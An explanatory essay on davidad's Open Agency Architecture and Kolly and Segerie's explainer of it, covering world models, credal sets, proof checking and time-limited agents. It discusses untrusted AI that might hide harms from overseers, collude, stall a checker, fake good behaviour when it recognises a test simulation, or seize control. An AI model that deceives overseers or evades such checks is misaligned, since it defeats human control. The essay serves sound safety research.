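# How Segerie and Kolly Explained Davidad's Open Agency Architecture

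## What was the plan, and why did it need explaining?

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without having to trust them. People and AI systems would together write a formal model of the world and a list of conditions, mostly harms to avoid. Other AI systems would search for a plan inside that model, and people would act on the plan only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met the conditions. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed the OAA on 20 December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a short post labelled "early draft". The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

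On 19 April 2023 Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explained the same plan at much greater length. They thought the proposal took extensive background knowledge to follow and had too few public explanations. They worked from conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread the result. The two posts are a good case for studying technical explanation because they describe the same plan, Dalrymple was involved in both, and they appeared only four months apart. The case also has some practical importance because the plan grew into Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

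### Distillation

Alignment researchers call this kind of work distillation, which means rewriting existing research so that more people can understand it. The machine-learning technique of the same name, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, is unrelated. Although the name suggests condensing, a dense technical text usually needs added examples and motivation, which make it longer. LessWrong's topic page *Open Agency Architecture* lists a reading time of 4 minutes for the draft and 21 minutes for the explainer.

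The best-known argument for distillation comes from Chris Olah and Shan Carter, in *Research Debt* (2017). Programmers speak of technical debt when they write code quickly and leave problems for later, and Olah and Carter saw the same pattern in research that nobody has properly digested or explained. Part of their argument is that in a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work, each spends effort a on explaining and effort b on understanding each colleague, so the effort per person grows roughly as a + bN. Extra effort spent explaining saves many times as much effort in understanding. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total.

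Still, few researchers did this work. Olah and Carter thought this was much more because distillation had no career path and did not count as a real contribution than because people wanted their results to look difficult. They also warned against handing distillation to non-experts, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, and that can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

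In *Call For Distillers* (2022), John Wentworth made the same complaint about alignment research, rating many of the field's technical researchers "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas. As evidence, he said that one of his own posts had come out about two months after he had the rough mathematics, because explaining it took that long. He described two jobs that others could take on. An independent distiller would explain published work from the outside, and an adjunct distiller would work alongside a researcher and write up that person's thinking as it developed. The scarce skill in the independent job was finding new examples and the intuitive story behind a piece of mathematics.

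Contests and a six-week practicum followed. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post found some of the resulting distillations great and many "kinda meh". The reviewer's plausible explanation was that people often write a distillation to learn a subject, before they are good at explaining it. Kolly and Segerie fall somewhere between Wentworth's two jobs, because they started from a public text but could also question the person who wrote it.

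### The aim and the division of labour

Dalrymple took the plan's aim from *AI Neorealism* (2022), a post he had published earlier the same month. It lists several routes to a catastrophe from which civilisation could never recover. A group of people might use AI to seize permanent control of the world, or an AI system might do so on its own. AI systems might also squeeze humans out of economic decisions through a long series of transactions that are each harmless on their own. The "acute risk period" is the time during which such dangers last. Dalrymple asked for the best strategy for building an AI system that would help end that period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo.

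This is a narrower goal than building an AI that shares all of humanity's values. Dalrymple conceded in the comments under the draft that the plan avoids the central problem of alignment, if that problem is to build a system that humanity would happily defer to forever. He called the plan a compromise that short timelines and slow theoretical progress had made necessary.

At the top level, the draft separates three stages. The first learns a world model from scientific data and elicits what human stakeholders want. The second uses that model to plan for what they want, and the third acts in real time. Dalrymple's precedent was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. A single neural network trained end to end would combine all three stages and give people no obvious point at which to inspect the result.

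A finer breakdown divides the work in this outline among people and specialised AI services. Services that Dalrymple calls modellers draft pieces of the world model, and people review them much as programmers review code. Other services, the elicitors, help people express their desiderata, the conditions that a plan must meet, in the model's formal language. Both also look for gaps. Some modellers generate scenarios that the current model permits but that would astonish a human, and some elicitors generate outcomes that satisfy every desideratum but that people would hate.

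Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, then searches for policies, which are rules that tell an AI system what to do given what it has seen and done so far. A verified simulator supplies the search with ways the current policy could go wrong. A bargaining solver calculates how well each candidate policy serves each stakeholder and picks a compromise that can't be improved for one without making another worse off. Stakeholders review the choice and decide, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to deploy it. The deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction and delegates jobs that need detailed perception to narrow, very short-lived policies. Dalrymple was less sure of these details than of the plan's overall shape.

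The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts "agencies" with unitary agents. A unitary agent has its own goals, forms plans internally where people may be unable to read them, and carries them out itself. In an open agency, generative models propose many plans on request, independent critics compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under budgets and deadlines. Human organisations already build factories roughly this way, and Drexler saw little to gain from merging planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process. He divides the work by role, and in principle an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. Kolly and Segerie credit Drexler with many of the plan's high-level ideas as well as its name. Drexler relies on a variety of critics to catch a bad plan, and Dalrymple's main addition in the OAA is to require a proven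 guarantee that covers every case the world model allows.

### Planning for the worst model

A proof about the future holds only relative to a model, and nobody knows exactly which model of the world is right. Dalrymple's answer was to keep many models at once in a credal set, a term that comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one probability function and the whole committee represents a state of belief. Dalrymple's sets are also convex, meaning they contain every weighted mixture of their members. They suit Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability can be assigned.

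A small example shows what difference this makes. Suppose that three world models, A, B and C, all fit the evidence, and that the desiderata permit at most a 1% chance of some serious harm. A proposed policy causes the harm with a probability of 0.2% in model A, 0.8% in model B and 3% in model C. An ordinary Bayesian planner gives each model a weight, say 90%, 9% and 1%, and takes the average:

0.90 × 0.2% + 0.09 × 0.8% + 0.01 × 3% = 0.282%

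The policy passes comfortably. A planner who uses the credal set looks at the worst case instead, which is 3%, and the policy fails.

The average passes only because of the weights. If the weight on model C rose from 1% to a little over 27%, with A and B keeping their ratio of ten to one, the average would cross the limit. A planner with no evidence favoring either weight has no good reason to let the result depend on that choice. The worst-case rule needs no weights, and it doesn't require checking every mixture in the set, because a mixture of the three models can't be riskier than the riskiest of them.

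However, this caution rules out every policy if the set includes a far-fetched model in which every action leads to disaster. The plan therefore keeps ordinary probabilities inside each model and takes the worst case only across models. A commenter on Dalrymple's draft thought that much of the plan's work lay in striking this balance. The set must be wide enough to contain some model that captures whatever harm a hostile AI tries to hide from its overseers, but narrow enough that some useful policies still pass. The commenter argued that if such a balance exists, a toy example should be able to demonstrate it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

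### Four hypotheses

The plan depends on four claims. One, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people can train a purely descriptive world model, with credal sets to express its uncertainty, that captures enough of the world's critical dynamics to end the acute risk period. A group of humans must also be able to understand the model fully, in the sense in which scientists understand existing science. Dalrymple considered this second requirement more speculative, because nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable, but he found it much more plausible than extracting the knowledge from a finished end-to-end network. He expected a world model to remain usable after people discarded whatever the AI had learned that did not fit into human understanding. A policy would not remain usable, because the best play can be beyond any human even when the rules are simple, as in Go. Dalrymple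 expected the modelling stage mostly to consolidate known science, and the planning stage to supply the faster-than-human engineering.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns what the plan must forbid ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). It proposes that there is a set of features of possible histories, each understandable to humans and each with a value of zero or below. If every feature stays near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity very probably survives. It must also be feasible to keep them there with accessible technology, since prohibitions that no policy could satisfy would be useless. Dalrymple placed the required property somewhere in the large gap between everything an idealised humanity would endorse and the bare minimum of not killing everyone. His optimism came largely from attempts by the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant to formalise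 boundaries, such as those around a living thing. He also pointed to law, where increasingly explicit definitions of harm seem to have done a lot to reduce it.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis was Dalrymple's claim that model checking could become feasible for trained policies, and soon enough for a coalition of AI developers to gain by switching to the method. Model checking means using an algorithm to prove that a system has a stated property in every case that a formal model allows. Very capable AI would speed up the checker without being able to affect its correctness.

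A simplified case shows how that is possible. Suppose the property is that a robot arm never exceeds a safe speed, whatever load it lifts between 0 and 10 kilograms. The checker calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the speed for the whole range. If that bound is too loose to settle the question, the checker splits the range in two and calculates a bound for each half. It keeps splitting until every piece has a bound under the limit or it finds a counterexample. This method is called branch and bound. An AI system can suggest where to split, and its suggestions can save or waste hours. But every piece still needs its own valid bound before the checker issues a proof, so a hostile AI could stall the check but could not get a dangerous policy through it.

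Dalrymple drew two further conclusions from this arrangement. The first is that AI systems that only suggest where to split have very little opportunity to collude. The second is that a proof that a policy stays within its formal conditions rules out every violation of them, whatever its cause, including violations by an AI that acts well during training while pursuing other ends. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model, so it depends heavily on Scientific Sufficiency.

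Dalrymple was most comfortable with the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, which holds that training can limit an agent's concerns to a fixed period, so that even a high-performing agent avoids lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody can later undo. One way to do this is to make the reward negative after a time limit. If a task can earn at most 10 points and running past the limit loses 20, the best strategy is to finish and shut down on time. A laundry-folding agent given ten minutes would have no reason to begin a takeover that needed a day. For the top-level policy, Dalrymple imagined a limit of decades, during which people could work on a more ambitious form of alignment.

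He believed that if any of the four claims proved false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is most plausible for model checking, because if it fails, there is no proof and nobody deploys anything. It is less plausible for the world model, because the proof would not reveal a mechanism that every modeller had overlooked. The search for surprising scenarios might reveal it, but is not guaranteed to.

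### Why the draft was hard to read

Dalrymple fitted nearly all of this into that four-minute read. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is one sentence of more than sixty words. The fine-grained diagram has around ten components, most of which get a sentence or two, and he assumed that readers already knew about sensor fusion and Pareto-optimal bargaining. He wrote that his quality bar was only "this is probably worth the reader's time", well short of the clearest account he could give, and he invited readers to contact him with questions.

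The notation made the plan even harder to follow. The draft gives the world model a type signature, a formula that specifies what kind of mathematical object goes in and what kind comes out. One of its symbols stands for a monad, a construction from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. A footnote explains the symbol, and also briefly covers the history of credal sets, their links to model checking, and which part of infra-Bayesianism the plan uses. The main text uses the word "infra-Bayesian" in the first hypothesis but never defines it. Readers who went to the source, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, found a theory of learning under Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel have since added a note directing newcomers elsewhere, because the sequence uses obsolete notation and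 "is not optimized for pedagogy".

Some of the most helpful material was in the comments, where Dalrymple had deferred further discussion and posted questions and answers in advance. These included his accounts of collusion and of why the desiderata had to be formal. Even readers who persevered understood only parts of the plan. The commenter who wrote about the balance in the credal sets had condensed it into a few paragraphs, and described the result as the fragment "that I was able to distill out into something that made sense to me". One of the explainer's two writers later recalled skimming the draft for fifteen minutes, not really understanding it, and deciding that it could never work. He saw something important in it only after thinking about it for longer.

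## How did the explainer make the plan easier to follow?

Segerie had experience teaching AI safety before explaining the plan. According to EffiSciences, a French non-profit that promotes and teaches AI safety, Segerie headed its AI safety unit and had led most of its AI projects since the organisation began. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) describes one of those projects, a university course of ten two-hour sessions for which Segerie had made about a thousand slides. There is less public information about Kolly, whose only LessWrong post under the name Gabin is the explainer.

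Kolly and Segerie contributed equally. They thanked seven people for comments, including Vanessa Kosoy, the co-creator of infra-Bayesianism. They also credited the field-building work of EffiSciences, which hosted a talk by Dalrymple for senior researchers. Dalrymple proofread the text and wrote much of the annex, which they edited only lightly. Segerie later said they had tried to draw out as much as they could of how Dalrymple saw the plan. Some of the explainer is therefore material that was not in the draft.

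### A route through the text

The explainer summarizes the whole plan in one sentence before giving any detail. AI systems just short of general human ability ("near-AGIs") help build a detailed simulation of the world. People then train an AI in the simulation and formally verify there that it "adheres to coarse preferences and avoids catastrophic outcomes". The draft's closest equivalent is a list of three stages (learning, planning and acting), which doesn't mention proof. The summary leaves out credal sets, stakeholders and time limits, but it is short enough to repeat. *Gaia Network*, a December 2023 post that proposed an incremental way to build the OAA, used the summary to introduce the plan.

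Next, Kolly and Segerie gave a reading guide with times. They suggested five minutes for the overview, five for the main diagram (ignoring the notation), ten for the most important components, and ten for the discussion of the hypotheses and everything after it. The total of half an hour is well over LessWrong's estimate for the entire post, so they evidently expected people to read slowly. They also told readers not to spend too long on the difficult parts. In one slip, they recommended the same starred sections both for a first reading and for "more technical details".

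Both posts begin with a "bird's-eye view" but order the rest differently. Dalrymple went from the three stages straight to the four hypotheses, so readers had to judge whether model checking was feasible before they had seen what the plan would check. Kolly and Segerie divided the plan into four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, examine the solution and carry it out. They named three of the hypotheses where the plan first depends on them. For example, they introduced Scientific Sufficiency alongside the world model, and model checking once there was a strategy to check. They discussed the hypotheses in full only after describing the components.

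Segerie and Kolly mark the important components with stars. Seven of the sixteen have one: the modellers, the world model, the elicitors, the main reinforcement learning, the model checking, the high-level policy and the time-limited training of narrow agents. This more than halves the number of parts a newcomer has to keep in mind. It is odd that the bargaining solver has no star, because political bargaining is among the main criticisms later in the post. A reader who follows the stars reaches that criticism without having read the solver's entry.

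### Analogies and notation

Kolly and Segerie used chess to explain the plan's structure. In their analogy, formalising reality and human preferences is like working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and devising a plan is like learning to play it well. The analogy keeps Dalrymple's distinction between a world model that people can understand and a policy that they may not understand. The only game in Dalrymple's draft is Go, which he used to make a point about MuZero.

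Segerie and Kolly suggested picturing the world model as a combination of Google Earth, GTA-4 (a crime game set in a detailed city) and Kerbal Space Program (a game about building and flying rockets). The comparison quickly shows that the model must be broad and work at several scales at once. It also suggests a single simulation that someone could run and watch, so they added that the result would look more like a collection of world models, because scientific theories compete. They explained the scales with a plainer example of a robot in a room. If a chemistry experiment is under way there, the model needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Otherwise, it can usually ignore the microscopic level.

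The best analogy came from Dalrymple. A person who knows very little about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. In the same way, the plan needs limits that prevent catastrophe, not a full theory of what people value. The analogy also fits the draft's scoring of features, since a feature could be worth 0 at any level up to 80 decibels and −5 at 85. The limit doesn't measure how good the music is, just as the plan's desiderata don't measure how good a safe outcome is. *Safety First*, a later post about the hypothesis behind this analogy, reproduced the passage.

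The post ends with a key to the symbols in the diagram. It starts with the standard terms of reinforcement learning: states, actions and observations. For a warehouse robot, the state would include the position of every box, while an observation might be one camera image. The world model has two parts. One turns a state into an observation, and the other takes the states so far and gives a credal set for what may come next. A policy returns probabilities for the next action. The certificate is a proof that the policy respects all the desiderata with a probability in a stated range.

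The draft's footnote explained only the symbols for credal sets and ordinary probability distributions. While writing the key, Kolly and Segerie found the way the notation assigned scores to desiderata "a little weird", and Dalrymple agreed that a list of pairs would be more natural.

### One component in both texts

The entry on elicitors shows what the rewriting did at the level of sentences.

| | The draft | The explainer |
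|---|---|---|
| What they are | AI services | Language models |
| Main job | Help people express desiderata in the world model's formal language | The same |
| Search for gaps | Generate trajectories that satisfy the desiderata but seem "normatively very disapproved-of by humans" | Find extreme situations "where desiderata are met but humans are unhappy" |
| Examples of desiderata | None | Do not increase people's probability of dying; do not physically hurt them |
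| Conflicts | Not in this entry | Desiderata usually conflict, so people need to reach a bargain |
| Why most are prohibitions | Not in this entry | The aim is to avoid catastrophe, without solving the whole problem of human values |
| Length | 44 words | About 130 words |

The first two sentences of the new entry follow the draft closely but are plainer and slightly shorter. The next five add examples and reasons, which account for all the extra length. The draft describes the search for loopholes but gives no example rule to test. The new entry supplies one, "do not physically hurt them", so a reader can start looking for loopholes, such as an AI that injures nobody but locks everyone indoors.

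One of the added sentences makes the entry harder to follow. It mentions that Dalrymple would express most desiderata in terms of Markov blankets, but the term is not defined. A Markov blanket is a boundary in a statistical model. Anything outside the boundary can affect the inside only through it. The annex gives a concrete example. Dalrymple expected that the OAA could protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross a person's boundary from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside it. Readers who skipped the annex, as the guide allowed, missed the clearest statement of what the desiderata would and would not cover.

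### Criticism and hope

Kolly and Segerie also raised doubts about the plan. They thought it would be so expensive that the major AI companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that it would need AI already very close to general human ability. These problems make each other worse, because the companies would have to pause just when continuing looked most rewarding. They also worried about how many separate parts had to work and about the limits of reinforcement learning, citing MuZero's trouble with Stratego, a board game in which players hide their pieces' identities.

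Their criticism of the politics was more specific. A bargaining solver can only calculate a compromise after someone has decided who the stakeholders are, and the candidates include countries, religions, companies and people not yet born. Someone must also decide how much weight each stakeholder gets and how to measure its gains and losses in every scenario. The draft has an agenda-setting system and a vote but does not settle who takes part.

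The world model drew the most technical doubts. As far as Kolly and Segerie knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. They also reported Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence, which is a serious obstacle for a project that needs many experts to check its work. They recommended settling the computational question and finding a formal language broad enough for all the sciences before doing much else.

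Segerie and Kolly were more reassuring about how much science the model needs, arguing that it requires nothing more fundamental than quantum chemistry. A policy that might interfere with experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN, they reasoned, would fail the check anyway. That argument works only if the model at least marks those experiments as having outcomes it cannot predict.

Segerie and Kolly based their hopes partly on precedents such as Google Maps, the International Space Station and Airbus models that have never had a severe accident. But engineers made aircraft reliable through long experience of failures, and people trying to control very powerful AI may not get many chances to learn that way. They also argued that AI capable of quickly coding something like *Microsoft Flight Simulator* could probably extract the relevant science from two million papers, which they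 called "only a bit more difficult". They gave little support for this, and a flight simulator is much easier to correct because its makers can compare it with real aircraft.

Segerie and Kolly were more convincing about the plan's side benefits. Better world models and clearer accounts of what people want would help other research even if the plan failed. An international project with something to offer each participant would also be easier to promote than a slowdown.

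Kolly and Segerie also added a comparison with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to build AI systems that would do alignment research and let them find the solution. They called this a "meta-level" plan, meaning a plan to get a plan, and preferred Dalrymple's approach because he had actually proposed something. But they thought building the world model would take more ability than writing papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and they regarded the ability to write such papers as the threshold at which AI could start improving itself. The OAA would therefore need robust global coordination to prevent a runaway process. Building AI that could help with alignment research seemed much easier to them, so OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic". They also suggested that OpenAI's automated researchers might come up with something like the OAA.

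### A roadmap and some first projects

The annex laid out the proposal as a schedule, which the draft doesn't have. Under the most ambitious version, academic experiments would begin in the third quarter of 2023 and projects inside AI companies in the fourth. In late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, the companies would formally agree to invest more in the OAA, which the roadmap calls "the critical thing". By 2029 an international consortium would be in place to build it.

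The annex also describes projects small enough for an intern. In one, researchers would train a language model to write formal models in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. Few English descriptions paired with PRISM models are available for training, so the language model would first translate existing collections of formal models into English, which is the easier direction. Researchers would then reverse the pairs and train it to translate English into PRISM.

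A second project would test the idea behind the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis. Existing model checkers use hand-written rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Researchers would record those decisions on many problems, train a language model to imitate them, and replace the rules with it. They would then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems, with larger rewards for faster solutions. Other projects included a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", to be followed by a model of an electricity grid. Unlike the draft's general invitation to get in touch, these proposals gave a sceptical reader something to test.

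The explainer combines three kinds of document. The overview and the components are an explanation, and the criticisms and the comparison with OpenAI are a review. The annex is closer to a prospectus, because Dalrymple wrote much of it and it sets out how to win over company executives. The headings and credits mostly make clear whose views are whose.

The post advocates fairly mildly for the plan. Kolly and Segerie wanted people to take it seriously and listed Dalrymple's knowledge and openness among their reasons for hope, but they also called it "crazy". They ended with a remark by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who doubted that the technical hopes would work out but thought the plan might be feasible if they did. In a reply under the post, Kolly expected to remain "a bit skeptical" until there was a mathematical model of human boundaries or a very convincing prototype. Dalrymple's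 involvement could have softened the criticism, but the published text still contains objections serious enough to make the plan fail.

### Two strawberries on a plate

A much shorter distillation had already appeared under Dalrymple's draft, in the comment about the balance in the credal sets. It follows one task from beginning to end, which is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical to each other at the cellular but not the molecular level, and do nothing else of consequence. The commenter wanted to find a logical statement whose proof would solve this problem.

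People first build a world model that they can understand, with quantum chemistry at the bottom and strawberries and plates at the top. To be cautious, they use a credal set, which is a set of models that they hope includes one close to reality. They can then write the statement to be proved, which is that under every model in the set, the policy very probably produces the two strawberries and has no other high-level effect. A capable but untrusted AI searches for a policy and a proof. If it succeeds, people run the policy, which completes the task and shuts down.

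This version leaves out the elicitors, the stakeholders and the bargaining, and a newcomer would struggle with its shorthand. But it shows how the parts depend on one another better than the explainer does. Kolly and Segerie gave each component its own illustration, so the reader moves from chess to video games to decibels without seeing the whole system work on one task. The strawberry example shows why the system needs a world model (the statement uses terms such as "plate") and why the AI that finds the policy does not have to be trustworthy.

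The commenter also acknowledged that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI. Any system able to find it, the commenter added, would put "adversarial pressure" on the statement, meaning that it could exploit any gap between the statement and what people meant.

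## What did the explainer lose, and where did readers get stuck?

The strawberry example relies on Dalrymple's guarantee, in the draft's Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, that AI can affect the checker's speed but not its correctness. He added in a comment that people would have to understand only the program that checks the proof, not the policy or the proof itself.

Kolly and Segerie left this guarantee out. In their version of the hypothesis, it should be possible to prove, mostly automatically, bounds on how well a policy meets the desiderata. Elsewhere they wrote that language models must guide the checker with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but they never explained that a bad heuristic can only waste time. A newcomer who knows that language models make things up could easily conclude that the proof is no more reliable than the model that helped find it.

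Nothing in the explainer contradicts the guarantee. The annex's project on heuristics offers larger rewards for speed, which makes sense if only speed is at stake. Kolly and Segerie added evidence of progress that the draft lacks. Researchers could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, although model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

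Kolly and Segerie also left out two smaller safeguards. They kept the search for loopholes in the desiderata but dropped the modellers' matching search for gaps in the world model. They replaced the stakeholders' final review and vote with interpretability research and red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail).

### Decades or a week

The draft suggests a time limit of decades for the top-level policy. Kolly and Segerie gave a week as their example, with a minute for the narrow agents, and reported that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding desiderata that would keep people safe for a few weeks. They did not mention that the time limit had changed.

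The plan itself seems to have changed. In a comment collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, which uses the explainer's numbers for the plan's steps, Dalrymple gave top-level agents a time limit of roughly days, after which human operators would decide whether to redeploy them. The longer limit had also suited a bigger job, since a footnote in the draft imagines the agent building "planetary-scale infrastructure" in an initial period after deployment, which nobody could do in a week.

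A shorter limit makes the desiderata easier to write, because they don't have to anticipate decades of change. But it makes more work for the operators, who would have to decide whether to continue more than a thousand times over twenty years of weekly terms. Each proof would also cover only its own week, so a policy could pass even if it released a pollutant that did no harm until the following month. Joe Collman, replying to Dalrymple, asked whether time-bounded goals "throw out any acceptability guarantee for outcomes beyond the time-bound".

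Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Given the one-week limit, this warning is puzzling unless the reader knows about the draft's figure or realises that operators might renew the policy many times.

### How much infra-Bayesianism?

Dalrymple called the world model "infra-Bayesian" in the draft, but he explained in a footnote that he mostly meant credal sets. He also ruled out infra-Bayesian physicalism, a more ambitious branch of the theory, because he thought that policies based on it would fail conservative safety conditions and that it would probably take more computation. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematics wiki, the theory's basic objects generalise credal sets, so the plan needs much less than the whole theory.

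Kolly and Segerie recommended infra-Bayesianism without this qualification, so Kosoy's figure of three people who fully understood the sequence seemed to apply to the plan. But an expert checking a model of, say, an electricity grid would not have to master a general theory of learning. The sequence itself is hard. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* describes a $500 prize, to which others added $980, for explaining the work in the language of game theory. No entry did exactly that, and the organiser paid 75% of the money to David Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction.

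The explainer's own case for the theory needs only credal sets. Its example is the Black-Scholes model, a standard formula for pricing options, which works until a crash that nobody could have assigned a probability. A planner can include the crash as a possibility without inventing a probability for it. The annex requires slightly more than ordinary credal sets, because it allows distributions whose probabilities add to less than one. Even so, the figure of three people exaggerates the obstacle, especially if software can hide the mathematics. Kolly and Segerie cited AlgebraicJulia, which tries to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians.

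### What does the world model have to know?

One reader of the explainer did not understand what a "formal world model" was and asked how it would handle a simple goal, a screen that reliably shows which Python program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The reader asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, or whether people would have to formally verify all the software and hardware. Kolly and Segerie had reported Dalrymple's belief that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The reader thought the cost of verified computers alone might refute this.

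The most useful reply came from someone who said they were not an expert. They suggested that, during training, the system would reject and penalise any action unless the world model could rule out with high confidence that it exploited a zero-day. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that easily pass this check.

The questioner agreed that certifying an action looked easier than certifying the computer. It requires showing only that the action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, not that the computer has no exploitable flaws. Adding a line to a text file, for example, should be easier to certify than installing a new program. But the questioner doubted that any such method was close to competitive with ordinary software. It seemed harder still to prove that a sentence would not persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand.

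Rejecting everything doubtful can also stop the system from doing anything at all, which Dalrymple considered the plan's most likely failure.

Another reader had moved on from the explainer to Dalrymple's August 2023 post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, and doubted that model checking could work even in principle. Kolly and Segerie had cited COOL-MC, a tool that can prove properties of agents trained on Atari games. As the reader understood it, the tool first maps the situations a policy can lead to and the chances of moving between them, and the real world has far too many situations for that.

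Dalrymple agreed that existing methods would probably not scale well. He proposed sorting the infinitely many possible states into a finite number of groups, with AI learning most of the grouping. For example, a checker might treat all temperatures between 20 and 21 degrees as one group and use the worst case within it. The resulting bounds would hold for the full model but might be too loose to be useful. He thought the hard part was finding a good framework for building world models out of smaller ones, and he wanted people to work on that first.

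A reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected to the explainer's claim that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels". This reader wrote that the word "only" greatly understated the difficulty. Simulations cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating even the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across can take hundreds of processor cores several days. A superintelligent AI might also design nanomachines that depend on a slight effect that the usual approximations miss.

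Someone replied that the AI could build a specialised predictor for quantum chemistry, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. That would help with speed, but the proof needs a guaranteed bound, which a usually accurate prediction doesn't provide. Kolly and Segerie had already conceded that nobody could simulate a whole room molecule by molecule, so the plan never depended on such a simulation.

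A better answer is to treat uncertain chemistry like zero-days. If scientists cannot settle whether a material is a superconductor, the credal set can include both possibilities, and the checker will reject any plan that is safe in only one of them. This keeps the proof sound but rules out some of the inventions people would most want from a superintelligent AI. That loss may be acceptable if a plan that uses only well-understood chemistry can end the acute risk period, but neither post describes such a plan.

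Readers also wondered how much of human society the model had to include. Kolly answered with what he called a very simplified and probably wrong version of Dalrymple's view. The agent has to be "locally nice", meaning it must not hurt people with weapons, remove their oxygen or expose them to radiation. The model therefore needs detailed physics and chemistry, but it can treat economics and politics more coarsely and should not simulate millions of people. If the results are bad, the stakeholders can change the desiderata or the model and train another agent once the time limit has passed.

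This covers physical harm better than persuasion. In his August 2023 post, Dalrymple suggested leaving human decisions highly uncertain in the model, so that the AI could best limit its effect on people's lives by not interfering with them. Wei Dai, in a reply collected on Dalrymple's comments page, did not see how this would work. Almost anything a useful AI does will indirectly affect people, so the system must allow such effects while still forbidding propaganda. A worst case broad enough to rule out propaganda may also rule out useful work.

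### The Truman Show

A reader who thought the simulation would take closer to sixty years than six proposed "The Truman Show for AI" as a shorter summary of the plan. In the film, a man grows up in a television studio without knowing that his world is a set. The comparison is easy to draw from the explainer, since its one-sentence summary mentions a "detailed world simulation" and its analogies come largely from video games.

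Others corrected the reader, explaining that the world model is closer to a very coarse projection of the world than to a convincing copy, and that the AI need not believe it is real. One reply described the plan as a set of nested boxes. The hardware sits in a shielded enclosure, the AI can only propose policies inside the formal model, and people use a policy only after verifying it. The AI might be entirely unaligned. Another reply said that the comparison better suited "simboxing", in which researchers test an AI inside a simulation and keep it from learning about the world outside.

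The distinction affects what counts as evidence of safety. In a Truman Show test, people watch how an AI behaves when it thinks its actions are real, so an AI that recognises the simulation can fake good behaviour. In Dalrymple's plan, the evidence is a proof about the policy, and the proof remains valid whatever the AI knows or suspects.

Another reader objected to the word "alignment", which they took to mean getting good things from AI. They thought the plan was mainly about preventing bad things, which they called safety. The objection is fair, because Kolly and Segerie introduced the plan as a way to address "the hard part of alignment", although Dalrymple had accepted in a comment under the draft that the plan bypassed the central problem.

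*Safety First* defends this order of work. If the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, people can remove the urgent danger without first making AI produce good outcomes, and can pursue full alignment later. Dalrymple said he could "hardly fail to endorse" a post made up mostly of quotations from him. The two goals are not completely separate, though, because in *A list of core AI safety problems* he wanted to specify the absence of catastrophe and perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks", such as supplying clean water.

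### An infra-Bayesian Super Mario

The toy infra-Bayesian "Super Mario" is the best-known of the annex's starter projects, but it has the vaguest description. Kolly and Segerie mention it twice in their post but do not say what the player would do, what would be uncertain or what result would count as success. By contrast, the project to train a language model as a heuristic has five numbered steps.

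A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year later wrote, "I have no idea what this could possibly mean". When the explainer came out, they had asked Kosoy, who could not guess either. This made the reader very sceptical of the whole plan, since the only part they knew anything about seemed to be nonsense.

The phrase makes sense if "infra-Bayesian" just means using credal sets. Suppose Mario lands on an icy platform, and the rules leave open whether he slides one, two or three tiles, without giving probabilities. If he lands with two tiles ahead of him, he is safe in the first two cases and falls in the third. A planner that guards against the worst case makes him land with at least three tiles ahead. Someone who knows the full theory has more to work out, because "infra-Bayesian" could describe the game, the player or the way the player learns. The missing qualification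 about credal sets probably added to the confusion.

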